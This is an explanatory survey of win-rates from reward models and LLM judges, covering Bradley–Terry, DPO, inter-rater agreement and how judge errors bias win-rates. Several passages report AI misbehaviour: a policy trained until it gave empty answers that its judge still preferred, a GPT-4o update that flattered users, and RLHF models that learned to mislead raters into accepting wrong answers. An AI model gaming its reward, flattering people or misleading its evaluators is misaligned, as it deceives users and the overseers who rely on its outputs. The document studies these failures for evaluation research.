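# Win-rates from reward models and LLM judges, and how far they track true preference

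## Win-rates and the judges that produce them

A win-rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one language model's answer to another's. Researchers use it to compare alignment methods, which train a language model to behave as people want. The judge is usually another model that stands in for those people. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on such a judge's verdicts until it returned an empty answer to all 16 sampled prompts. The same judge still preferred the trained model to its earlier version on more than 70% of prompts.

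### One comparison, from prompt to verdict

Two models answer the same prompt, such as a request to explain a tax form. One is the policy, the language model being trained or evaluated. The other is the baseline, a fixed model whose answers serve as the standard of comparison. A judge sees the prompt and both answers and picks the better one. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a person judges by general criteria such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

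When a language model does the judging, those criteria go into written instructions. For general requests, Oh and colleagues used a template that describes the model as an expert evaluator, presents the user's instruction and two answers labelled 0 and 1, and lists five criteria: instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and overall quality. The model must reply with one of the two labels and no explanation.

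The evaluator repeats this over a set of N prompts and averages, counting a tie as half a win:

$$\text{win-rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{N}$$

Suppose the policy wins on six prompts out of ten, loses on three and ties on one. If a tie counts as half a win, the policy's win-rate is 6.5/10, or 65%, and the baseline's is 3.5/10, or 35%, so the two add up to 100%. Without the half-credit they would be 60% and 30%, and neither could be worked out from the other alone. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) lists this symmetry as a property worth keeping in any corrected win-rate. It also lists the property that a model compared with itself scores 50%, which makes 50% the score for no difference.

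Some evaluations record more than which answer the judge prefers. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for running such comparisons. By default, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 10, and the library converts the gap between the scores into a win probability, σ(0.3 × gap), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.57 and a lead of nine points gives 0.94. If the six wins in the example above were all by one point and the three losses all by three points, the policy would look slightly worse than the baseline, with an average win probability of about 48%, even though counting verdicts from the same scores gives it a win-rate of 65%.

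Win-rates are calculated the same way whether the judge is a panel of people or a model, but they describe the preferences of whichever judge was used. The target win-rate is the share of comparisons the policy would win under the preference the evaluation aims to measure, and researchers disagree about what that preference is. The proxy win-rate is the share it wins according to a proxy judge, which is any model that replaces human raters. A model judge always produces a proxy win-rate, and the reader has to infer the target win-rate from it.

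### Reward models and LLM judges

One kind of proxy judge is the reward model, which gives a prompt and an answer a single number as their score. Developers often build it from a language model by adding a layer on top that outputs that number, and they train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. The labels record only which answer won, so the developers need some rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it this way, with r for the score, x for the prompt and y₁ and y₂ for the answers:

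$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

A score gap of 1 corresponds to a win probability of e/(1 + e), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the choices people made. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the human-preferred response's score minus the other response's score. The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point lower.

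The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no predicted choice, so a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another do not show that the first answer was better. Win-rates also tend to ignore the size of the difference. A reward model picks the answer with the higher score, and a plain count of verdicts treats a lead of 0.1 as a full win, even though Bradley–Terry gives it a win probability of only 52.5%.

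The other kind is the LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. It needs no training for the task. In MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 multi-turn questions, GPT-4 grades single answers from 1 to 10, while the template from Oh and colleagues is for choosing between two. Wei and colleagues define an LLM judge as a model together with a prompt template, because language models are more sensitive than people to the wording of instructions. By this definition, a report that names only the model doesn't fully specify the judge.

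*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes reward models with a single score as efficient to run but unable to explain why one answer won, and prompted judges as having broad general knowledge but no structured procedure for evaluation. It also covers an intermediate type, the generative reward model, which is trained to judge but writes out a judgment in words before it gives a preference. Some generative reward models use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for marking an answer.

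### How training uses a judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model inside the training loop. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues set out, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on high-quality example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, collect people's choices and fit a reward model to them. In the last phase the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximizes

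$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

which is the average score minus a penalty. Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this phase, and β sets how expensive it is to move away from that copy.

The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's answer distribution has moved from its starting point. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over all possible answers, weighted by how often the trained policy gives each one. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. If a policy started out giving two answers equally often and now gives one of them 90% of the time, the value is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. KL divergence doesn't measure quality, since a policy that improved and one that got worse can have moved equally far. Rafailov and colleagues penalize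 this movement because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and because the policy may otherwise collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that paper introduced, drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra. For the policy that maximizes the objective above, the reward of an answer equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels, and the probability of a recorded choice depends on nothing but the policy's own probabilities and those of the frozen copy. Developers can then train on the choices directly, with y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one:

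$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start, the policy equals its copy, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly.

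The original form of DPO trains on a fixed set of labeled pairs, which may come from another model and look little like the policy's current answers. Online DPO collects the pairs during training. In the loop that Oh and colleagues ran for 625 steps, the current policy writes several candidate answers to each prompt, a selection rule picks some pairs, a proxy judge labels the winner of each, and the policy learns from those labels before it writes the next batch. The labels therefore apply to answers from the current policy or a recent version of it. However, a judge has to be available throughout the run, and waiting for a human panel every few minutes is hardly practical.

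### Labeling, rewarding, scoring

A judge can be used at three points in a study. It can label training data by choosing the preferred answer in the pairs that DPO or a reward model learns from. It can reward the policy by scoring answers during reinforcement learning. It can also score the final comparison, which produces the win-rate. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) mentions further uses of reward models, including filtering data and reranking, where the model picks the best of several finished answers, but what follows mostly concerns the three uses above.

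Studies combine the roles of reward models and LLM judges differently. *RightDiff* (2026) includes an experiment that uses them only for labeling. It trains one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by DPO on preferences from several sources, including two reward models that give single scores, GPT-4o as a prompted judge, and a rubric-based reward model. In RLHF, a reward model supplies the reward, and an LLM judge may then score the outcome.

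Sometimes the same judge labels the training pairs and computes the win-rate. Oh and colleagues outline a method with a separate judge for evaluation, but in their experiments one judge does both. Beaver-7B, the reward model that preferred the empty answers, had both roles. A rising win-rate then shows that the policy has learned to satisfy the judge, but not whether it learned the judge's sound preferences or its mistakes, because the final comparison contains the same mistakes. A held-out judge, which researchers use only for evaluation, removes this particular overlap.

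### Why proxies replaced human raters

The best-known human alternative is Chatbot Arena, a public website where a user sends one prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes the resulting strengths on the Elo scale used in chess. A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to an expected win-rate of 64%, and a Bradley–Terry gap of 1 is about 174 Elo points. Dubois and colleagues called it the largest publicly available human evaluation in 2024, but judged it unusable for developing models because of the cost of running so many live comparisons.

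That cost is the main reason for the switch. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) put the cost of evaluating one model at $10 to $20 with automatic benchmarks. They listed the cost for Chatbot Arena, which needs more than 10,000 prompts per model, only as "Very High". LLM judges have become cheaper since. The prompted judges that Lushtaku and colleagues tested in 2026 cost between 25 cents and $4.16 per 1,000 judgments. At those prices, a developer can afford to compare twenty versions of a model overnight, which is too little time to recruit and brief human raters.

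Repeatability is the other attraction, though it is not guaranteed. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) used GPT-4o instead of people as the reference for its main experiments, partly because others could reproduce the result. Wei and colleagues point out that an LLM judge can still contradict itself on an identical prompt when its settings leave some randomness in how it picks words. A company can also change a judge that runs on its servers without notice, or withdraw it. Lushtaku and colleagues note that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which several benchmarks use as a judge. An open-weight model avoids that problem because anyone can download and keep its parameters.

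Two automatic benchmarks recur in this literature. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts drawn from Chatbot Arena conversations. Its judge rates each pair of answers on a five-point scale, from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other, and rates every pair in both orders to guard against position bias. A second version of Arena-Hard has 750 prompts and newer baselines.

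The table gives each benchmark's original set-up, followed by the win-rates that Lushtaku and colleagues obtained for two open-weight models. They replaced the original judges with Gemma-4-31B and used the same scoring instructions throughout.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Original judge | Qwen3.5-9B | Olmo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 54% |
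| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo | 81% | 53% |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | 50% | 15% |

Olmo-3-7B-Think beats the baseline slightly more often than not on the first two benchmarks and loses heavily on the last. The model and the judge are the same throughout, but the prompts and baselines differ. The same model can therefore have a win-rate of 53% or 15%, and neither figure means much without knowing which answers the model was compared against.

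## What "true preference" can mean and how it is measured

A win-rate is also hard to interpret unless it is clear whose preference it estimates. In the earlier example of a request to explain a tax form, the person who asked might click on the friendlier of two answers after ten seconds. Most members of a panel might choose the other one, and a tax adviser might prefer either. The person might also change their mind after looking up the rules, or after the tax office sends the form back. Any of these preferences could be the target, and each requires different data.

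### Five candidates for the target

The easiest candidate for "true preference" to collect is one user's quick vote. A study needs only the prompt, the two answers and a click, which is what Chatbot Arena collects. The voter wrote the prompt, so they know what they wanted. But nobody checks whether the voter read both answers to the end, and no other user votes on the same pair.

If true preference means the choice of most raters, a study needs several people to judge each pair. It should also keep every individual choice, since a 3–2 split and a 5–0 vote produce the same majority. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 3,000 such votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. These raters hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what a user would want.

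Experts in a field can prefer different answers than lay raters do. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo to 25 prompts from its own field, and ten lay users per field did the same. GPT-4, as the judge, agreed with the lay users 80% of the time in both fields, but with the dietitians only 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of nonspecific symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked problems like this and gave an answer's level of detail as a reason for preferring it. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points and lowered its agreement with the lay users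 by the same amount.

Those percentages are rough because each field had only 25 prompts, but a larger study found a similar pattern. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets of human judgments. Where people had given graded scores, every model's scores correlated better with those of non-experts than with those of experts. The researchers speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up. They averaged over datasets with different tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

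The fourth candidate is what a person would prefer after checking the answers. To measure it, a study would have to record a first choice, give the rater time and sources to check the claims, and then ask again. Zheng and colleagues did something close to this by showing raters GPT-4's reasoning when their choice differed from GPT-4's. Raters called the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%, which suggests many first choices were not settled. However, the raters saw only arguments against their own choice, so every change moved them toward GPT-4, and some raters may have been persuaded rather than corrected.

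The last candidate for true preference is the benefit an answer brings, which a study can only observe later. Han, Cho and Bak (2026), in *MindTailor*, came closer to measuring it than most by asking 50 people who had sought emotional support online to rate the perceived helpfulness and trustworthiness of answers to their own posts, and to say how willing they would be to use the system. These ratings are still impressions. To measure benefit, the researchers would have had to follow up weeks later and compare people who received different answers.

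### How far people agree with one another

On the first question of each MT-Bench conversation, Zheng and colleagues found that two raters chose the same answer 81% of the time when ties were left out and 63% of the time when they were included. Random choices would match 50% and 33% of the time. Agreement is higher without ties partly because leaving them out removes many of the comparisons that people found hard to decide. Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4's verdict-level agreement with people, meaning how often the judge and a human choose the same answer in a single comparison, was 85% without ties and 66% with them.

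In newer studies, agreement between people ranges from near-unanimity to little better than chance, depending on what they have to decide. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers marked whether answers to Brazilian university entrance questions met specific criteria. Raters in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) decided whether an answer committed a particular violation listed in a rubric. In a much more subjective task in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

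| Study | What people decided | Agreement between two people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, without ties | Better of two answers | 81% | 85% |
| Zheng and colleagues, with ties | Better of two answers, or a tie | 63% | 66% |
| Szymanski and colleagues, experts | Better of two answers on diet or mental health | 73% | 60–64% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | More persuasive of two arguments | 56% | 72%, with the majority |
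| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether an answer commits a listed violation | 89% | 87% |
| *BLUEX v2* | Whether an exam answer meets a criterion | 94.5% | 87–89.5% |

Raw percentages flatter tasks where one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The exam reviewers' 94.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.82, which implies that their marks would have matched about 69% of the time by chance. For MT-Bench without ties, where chance agreement is 50%, the same formula gives 0.62.

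Agreement on scores is harder still to compare, because researchers usually report it as a correlation. The nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The figure for the 16 experts in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) was only 0.158, but they gave nearly everything close to the top score. Two raters who give almost every answer a 5 agree most of the time, yet their scores can be barely correlated. Neither figure measures how often two people would pick the same winner.

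### Why human disagreement limits a judge's score

When people disagree about a pair of answers, no judge can match them all. Let p be the share who would choose the more popular answer. Two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A judge that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random person with probability p, and no judge can do better.

Suppose that p is the same in every comparison. MT-Bench's 81% then implies a p of about 0.89, since 0.894² + 0.106² ≈ 0.81, and the best possible judge would agree with single votes 89% of the time. But suppose instead that people are unanimous on 62% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. Two people again agree 81% of the time (62% plus half of 38%), and now the best possible judge also reaches only 81%. In general, if two people agree on a share A of comparisons, the limit for a judge lies in this range:

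$$A \;\le\; \text{best possible agreement with single votes} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

GPT-4's 85% agreement with people doesn't show that it judges better than they do, even though they agree with each other only 81% of the time. A judge that sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues use the agreement between one person and the majority, which was 90% without ties, as an upper bound for the judge. That bound is probably a little high, since each person's vote helps to form the majority.

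The limit on a judge's measured agreement with people is higher when the reference is a pooled human verdict instead of a single vote. In a study of persuasiveness where two people agreed 56% of the time, no judge could match single votes more than about 67% of the time, but the study's judge matched the majority 72% of the time. Similarly, Bavaresco and colleagues found that in recipe generation, single raters had an average correlation of 0.65 with the pooled human score, while GPT-4o had 0.78. A judge that "beats human agreement" may therefore only be less noisy than one person.

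With a single vote per comparison, researchers can't tell how high the limit on agreement between judges and voters is. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites an analysis by the Arena team in which the human voter agreed with twelve unanimous LLM judges only 60.6% of the time. Perhaps the judges had picked the more popular answer and individual voters were erratic, or perhaps the judges share a taste that most voters don't. A second person's vote on each of the same comparisons could distinguish these explanations. If the judges had always picked the more popular answer, two voters would agree at most 60.6% of the time, so a rate of 80%, for example, would mean that the judges had sometimes picked the less popular one.

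### When more than one verdict is defensible

Even a single rater may find two verdicts equally reasonable, for example when a comment is toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most studies use forced choice, where the rater has to pick one option. A response set instead contains every option the rater considers reasonable.

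Forced choice can make a good judge look bad. Suppose people consider 40 comments toxic on one reading and harmless on another, but all choose "not toxic" when they must pick one label. Judge A also identifies both readings but outputs "toxic" when it must pick one. Judge B identifies only the harmless reading, so it matches the human label on all 40 comments, while A matches none. Yet a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic needs judge A, because B would let all 40 through.

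More labels of the same kind don't solve this. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the underlying response sets only if the task specifies how raters should choose when several options seem right. Otherwise, infinitely many combinations of response sets fit the same data. For example, if 70% of raters say "not toxic", those raters may all have ruled out "toxic", or half of them may have found either label acceptable.

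To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers tested eight commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They queried each judge ten times per item, both with forced choice and with response sets. They then picked the best judge according to various measures of agreement with people and checked how well it filtered out unwanted content and estimated how common a property is. For pairwise comparisons, that estimate is a win-rate.

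On the toxicity task, Mistral Small was the best judge when the researchers compared the judges' decisions with human response sets, but the usual forced-choice validation ranked it seventh out of eight. Forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, even though its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's. On a summary-fluency task, using a poorly suited agreement measure to pick the judge added 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

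The human side of this comparison is partly hypothetical because the datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and they varied that probability over the range they had measured in the LLM judges. The experiment therefore shows that using forced-choice ratings can lead to selecting the wrong judge under plausible assumptions, but not how often this has happened. The tasks also involved rating outputs for particular properties, so the results may differ for general preferences between two chatbot answers.

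For pairwise comparisons, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a clearly defined tie option. MT-Bench raters had a tie button, but their instructions were to use it sparingly, so some of the choices behind the 81% may have come from raters who could have accepted either answer.

### When people approve of the wrong answer

Even when people agree, their votes can favor an answer that doesn't serve them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and too quick to agree with users. The company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because early tests suggested that users liked it.

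The evidence that people generally vote for flattery is weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM grader to score how strongly answers in three datasets of human choices validated the user's claims, then compared preferred answers with rejected ones. The preferred answer was more validating somewhat more often than it was less validating. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers play the part of users, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally validating.

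Some of the preference for validating answers is legitimate, since a correct claim deserves agreement, so the cases where the user is wrong are more informative. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap in favor of the more validating answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less validating answer. The datasets differ in both prompts and raters, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions matter too, because a Chatbot Arena voter may pick a personal favorite while a Community Alignment annotator may think more about values. All of these figures depend on an LLM grader, although it matched the majority label of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items.

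People can also approve of an answer because they fail to notice that it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with RLHF and then gave people a few minutes to decide whether the models' answers were correct. The training made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. The models are old and the raters were short of time, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems. But raters could still approve wrong answers wherever checking takes longer than they have, and a majority vote doesn't help if most of them miss the same error.

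### The case for human votes

Human votes are still often the best reference available. A Chatbot Arena voter knows what they wanted when they wrote the prompt, while an outside judge has to guess. Experts and long-term follow-up provide information that votes lack, but they take more money or time. Szymanski and colleagues paid each expert $75 to compare 25 pairs of answers, and a study of benefits might have to run for months.

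Random noise in votes also matters much less for a win-rate than for a single verdict. With 400 independent votes on two models, the standard error of the win-rate is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a model that wins 60% of the time from one that wins 50%, even if each vote is unreliable. More votes don't reduce a bias that voters share or a shared inability to spot errors. Reducing those takes different raters or more time per comparison, and the results from Community Alignment suggest that at least one such bias, a preference for flattery, is absent in some groups of raters.

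Replacing people with a stronger model doesn't avoid the problem. Some studies use such a model as a gold judge, treating its verdicts as the truth, as Liu, Liu and Cohan did with GPT-4o. But researchers usually justify this by pointing to the model's agreement with human raters in earlier tests, so its verdicts can't show whether those raters were right. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may agree because they have similar biases.

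Different measures of preference sometimes give the same winner. In the emotional-support study by Han and colleagues, LLM judges, five evaluators with graduate training in psychology, and the 50 people who had asked for support all preferred the same system overall. Agreement between such different groups is better evidence than a high score from any one of them, but it doesn't show that the answers helped.

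How much weight votes deserve depends on the request. Someone who asks for a birthday poem mostly wants one they like, so an expert has little basis for overruling them. But if they ask for a diet plan for diabetes, they may not be able to tell that the answer they prefer is dangerous.

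## How judging errors change a win-rate

Once an evaluation has a target, such as the majority choice of a panel, researchers can count how often a judge disagrees with it. A missed win occurs when the panel prefers the policy's answer but the judge prefers the baseline's, and a false win is the reverse. Missed wins lower the proxy win-rate and false wins raise it, so the error in the win-rate depends on how far the two cancel out.

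### From error rates to a proxy win-rate

Suppose that the judge and the policy stay fixed and that there are no ties. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of the policy's true wins that it calls wins. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of the policy's true losses that it calls losses. If the target win-rate is t, the judge correctly calls a share q₁t of all comparisons wins and wrongly calls a further (1 − q₀)(1 − t) wins. The proxy win-rate w is the sum of the two:

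$$w = q_1 t + (1 - q_0)(1 - t)$$

In medical screening, this formula shows how an imperfect test distorts the estimated share of people with a disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) build on that use in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also holds for win-rates.

If the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses, so that q₁ = q₀ = q, the formula simplifies to

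$$w - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2q - 1)\left(t - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A judge that is right 80% of the time therefore gives a win-rate 60% as far from 50% as the target win-rate. It turns a target win-rate of 60% into 56%, and one of 40% into 44%. If the judge's accuracy q is between 0.5 and 1, it still identifies the winner but makes the lead look smaller. At q = 0.5 the judge does no better than chance, and every policy scores 50%.

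Unequal error rates also shift the proxy win-rate. If a policy is as good as the baseline (t = 0.50) and the judge has q₁ = 0.85 and q₀ = 0.75, the proxy win-rate is 0.85 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.55. In 1,000 comparisons, the judge misses 75 of the policy's 500 wins but counts 125 of its 500 losses as wins, a net gain of 50. With this judge, any policy whose target win-rate is between about 42% and 50% appears to beat the baseline when it actually loses.

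The same judge understates the win-rate of a very good policy. At t = 0.80 the measured win-rate is 73%, because wins are so much more common than losses that the judge misses more wins than it wrongly adds. The two kinds of error cancel exactly at t = (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), which is 62.5% here.

A judge's error rates can differ even if it doesn't favor the policy. Judges make more mistakes on close comparisons, so a policy that wins clearly and loses narrowly will have few missed wins and many false ones. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect with GPT-5 as the judge, using reference scores that probably came from a model rather than people. The test covered pairs of answers that GPT-5 had scored equally when rating them separately. When it compared them directly, it picked the better answer 66% of the time if the reference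 scores were close and 94% of the time if they were far apart. With these accuracies, a policy whose comparisons were half clear wins and half narrow losses would have a proxy win-rate of 64% and a true win-rate of 50%. The true win-rate counts all wins equally, though someone who thinks clear wins should count for more may not mind the difference.

### When the error rates depend on the policy

If q₁ and q₀ are the same for every policy, the ranking survives, even when the two rates are unequal. Subtracting one proxy win-rate from another gives

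$$w_A - w_B = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)(t_A - t_B)$$

Statisticians call the factor q₁ + q₀ − 1 Youden's J. It is positive for any judge that does better than chance, so the better method stays ahead. With J = 0.6, a true lead of 5 points shrinks to 3, and a researcher needs nearly three times as many prompts to detect it.

A judge can reverse the order of two methods when its error rates differ between them. Suppose method A has a target win-rate of 55%, and the judge is right about 80% of its wins and 80% of its losses. Method B has a target win-rate of 48%, but the judge is more lenient toward it and is right about 90% of its wins and 65% of its losses (q₁ = 0.90, q₀ = 0.65). The formula gives 0.80 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.53 for A and 0.90 × 0.48 + 0.35 × 0.52 = 0.614 for B. The table shows the same calculation as counts.

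| Out of 1,000 prompts | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True wins | 550 | 480 |
| Wins the judge misses | 110 | 48 |
| Losses the judge calls wins | 90 | 182 |
| Wins the judge reports | 530 | 614 |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 770 |

Method B is 7 points worse on the target but 8.4 points better on the proxy. A much smaller difference in error rates would also reverse the order. If B's rates were 0.85 and 0.75, its proxy win-rate would be 53.8%, still higher than A's.

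Such differences could arise, for example, because B writes longer answers or is related to the judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) connects them to what epidemiologists call differential misclassification. It notes that they can also arise between versions of one system, since every release changes the outputs that an unchanged judge assesses.

Some evidence suggests that judges' errors depend on the model they evaluate. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), language models marked other models' answers to questions from HELM, a collection of benchmarks. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the judge's own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The result concerns accuracy on questions with correct answers, so it may not carry over fully to preferences.

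Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treated GPT-5's scores as the reference standard for answers from five policies. They used one policy's answers to learn how to convert a cheaper judge's scores into GPT-5's, then applied the conversion to the others. It worked for three of them but overrated a deliberately unhelpful policy by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Lee and colleagues used human votes as their reference and ranked six models from Chatbot Arena by win-rate on 100 random samples of the votes. Rankings based on Gemini-3-Flash's raw verdicts never matched the human ranking, and typically had one pair of models in the wrong order. The samples overlapped heavily, so the 100 results are far from independent.

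### Noise, bias and more prompts

Using more prompts doesn't correct method B's win-rate. With 500 prompts, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 66%. With 10,000, it runs from 60.4% to 62.4%. The target is 48%, so the extra prompts only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Lee and colleagues simulated this problem with a judge that had q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, using 1,000 items per evaluation. The ordinary 95% interval almost never contained the true win-rate, except at the few true win-rates where the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled. Landesberg and Narayan found the same problem with average scores instead of win-rates. In 50 repetitions, the intervals from raw judge scores never contained the reference value from GPT-5.

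Confidence intervals of this kind measure only noise, the error that averages out over repetitions, and not bias, the error that remains. The random choice of prompts causes noise in a win-rate, but a judge's mistakes can cause bias even when they are random. For example, a judge that gives the correct verdict on 60% of prompts and flips a coin on the rest is right 80% of the time, but it pulls every win-rate toward 50% no matter how many prompts there are.

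A judge can also be consistent and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, LLaMA-3-8B scored 300 answers from a small GPT-2 model three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers. But its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.275 and were 23 points too high on average. Both models are small and old, so current judges may do much better, but repeating the same prompt wouldn't show whether they do.

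Using several judges reduces only the errors they don't share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten LLM judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. A standard formula shows how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information, with n for the number of judges and ρ for the correlation:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

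If the correlation stayed at 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would give less information than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

### What raw agreement and kappa leave out

Researchers usually validate a judge by its raw agreement with people. This figure adds up the two kinds of mistake, whereas the error in a win-rate is the difference between them. With both kinds counted as shares of all comparisons,

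$$1 - \text{agreement} = \text{false wins} + \text{missed wins}$$

$$w - t = \text{false wins} - \text{missed wins}$$

A judge's agreement with people only limits how wrong its win-rates can be. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time on MT-Bench, so a win-rate based on its judgments could be off by up to 15 points in either direction. The error is that large only if all the mistakes favor the same side, and it is zero if the mistakes are evenly split.

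Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can also be the same for judges with different win-rates. The next table shows three hypothetical judges with the same agreement on a policy whose target win-rate is 50%. A judge would match half of the human choices on this policy by chance, whatever its own win-rate, so all three also have the same kappa.

| q₁ | q₀ | Agreement | Kappa | Proxy win-rate |
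|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 80% | 0.60 | 55% |
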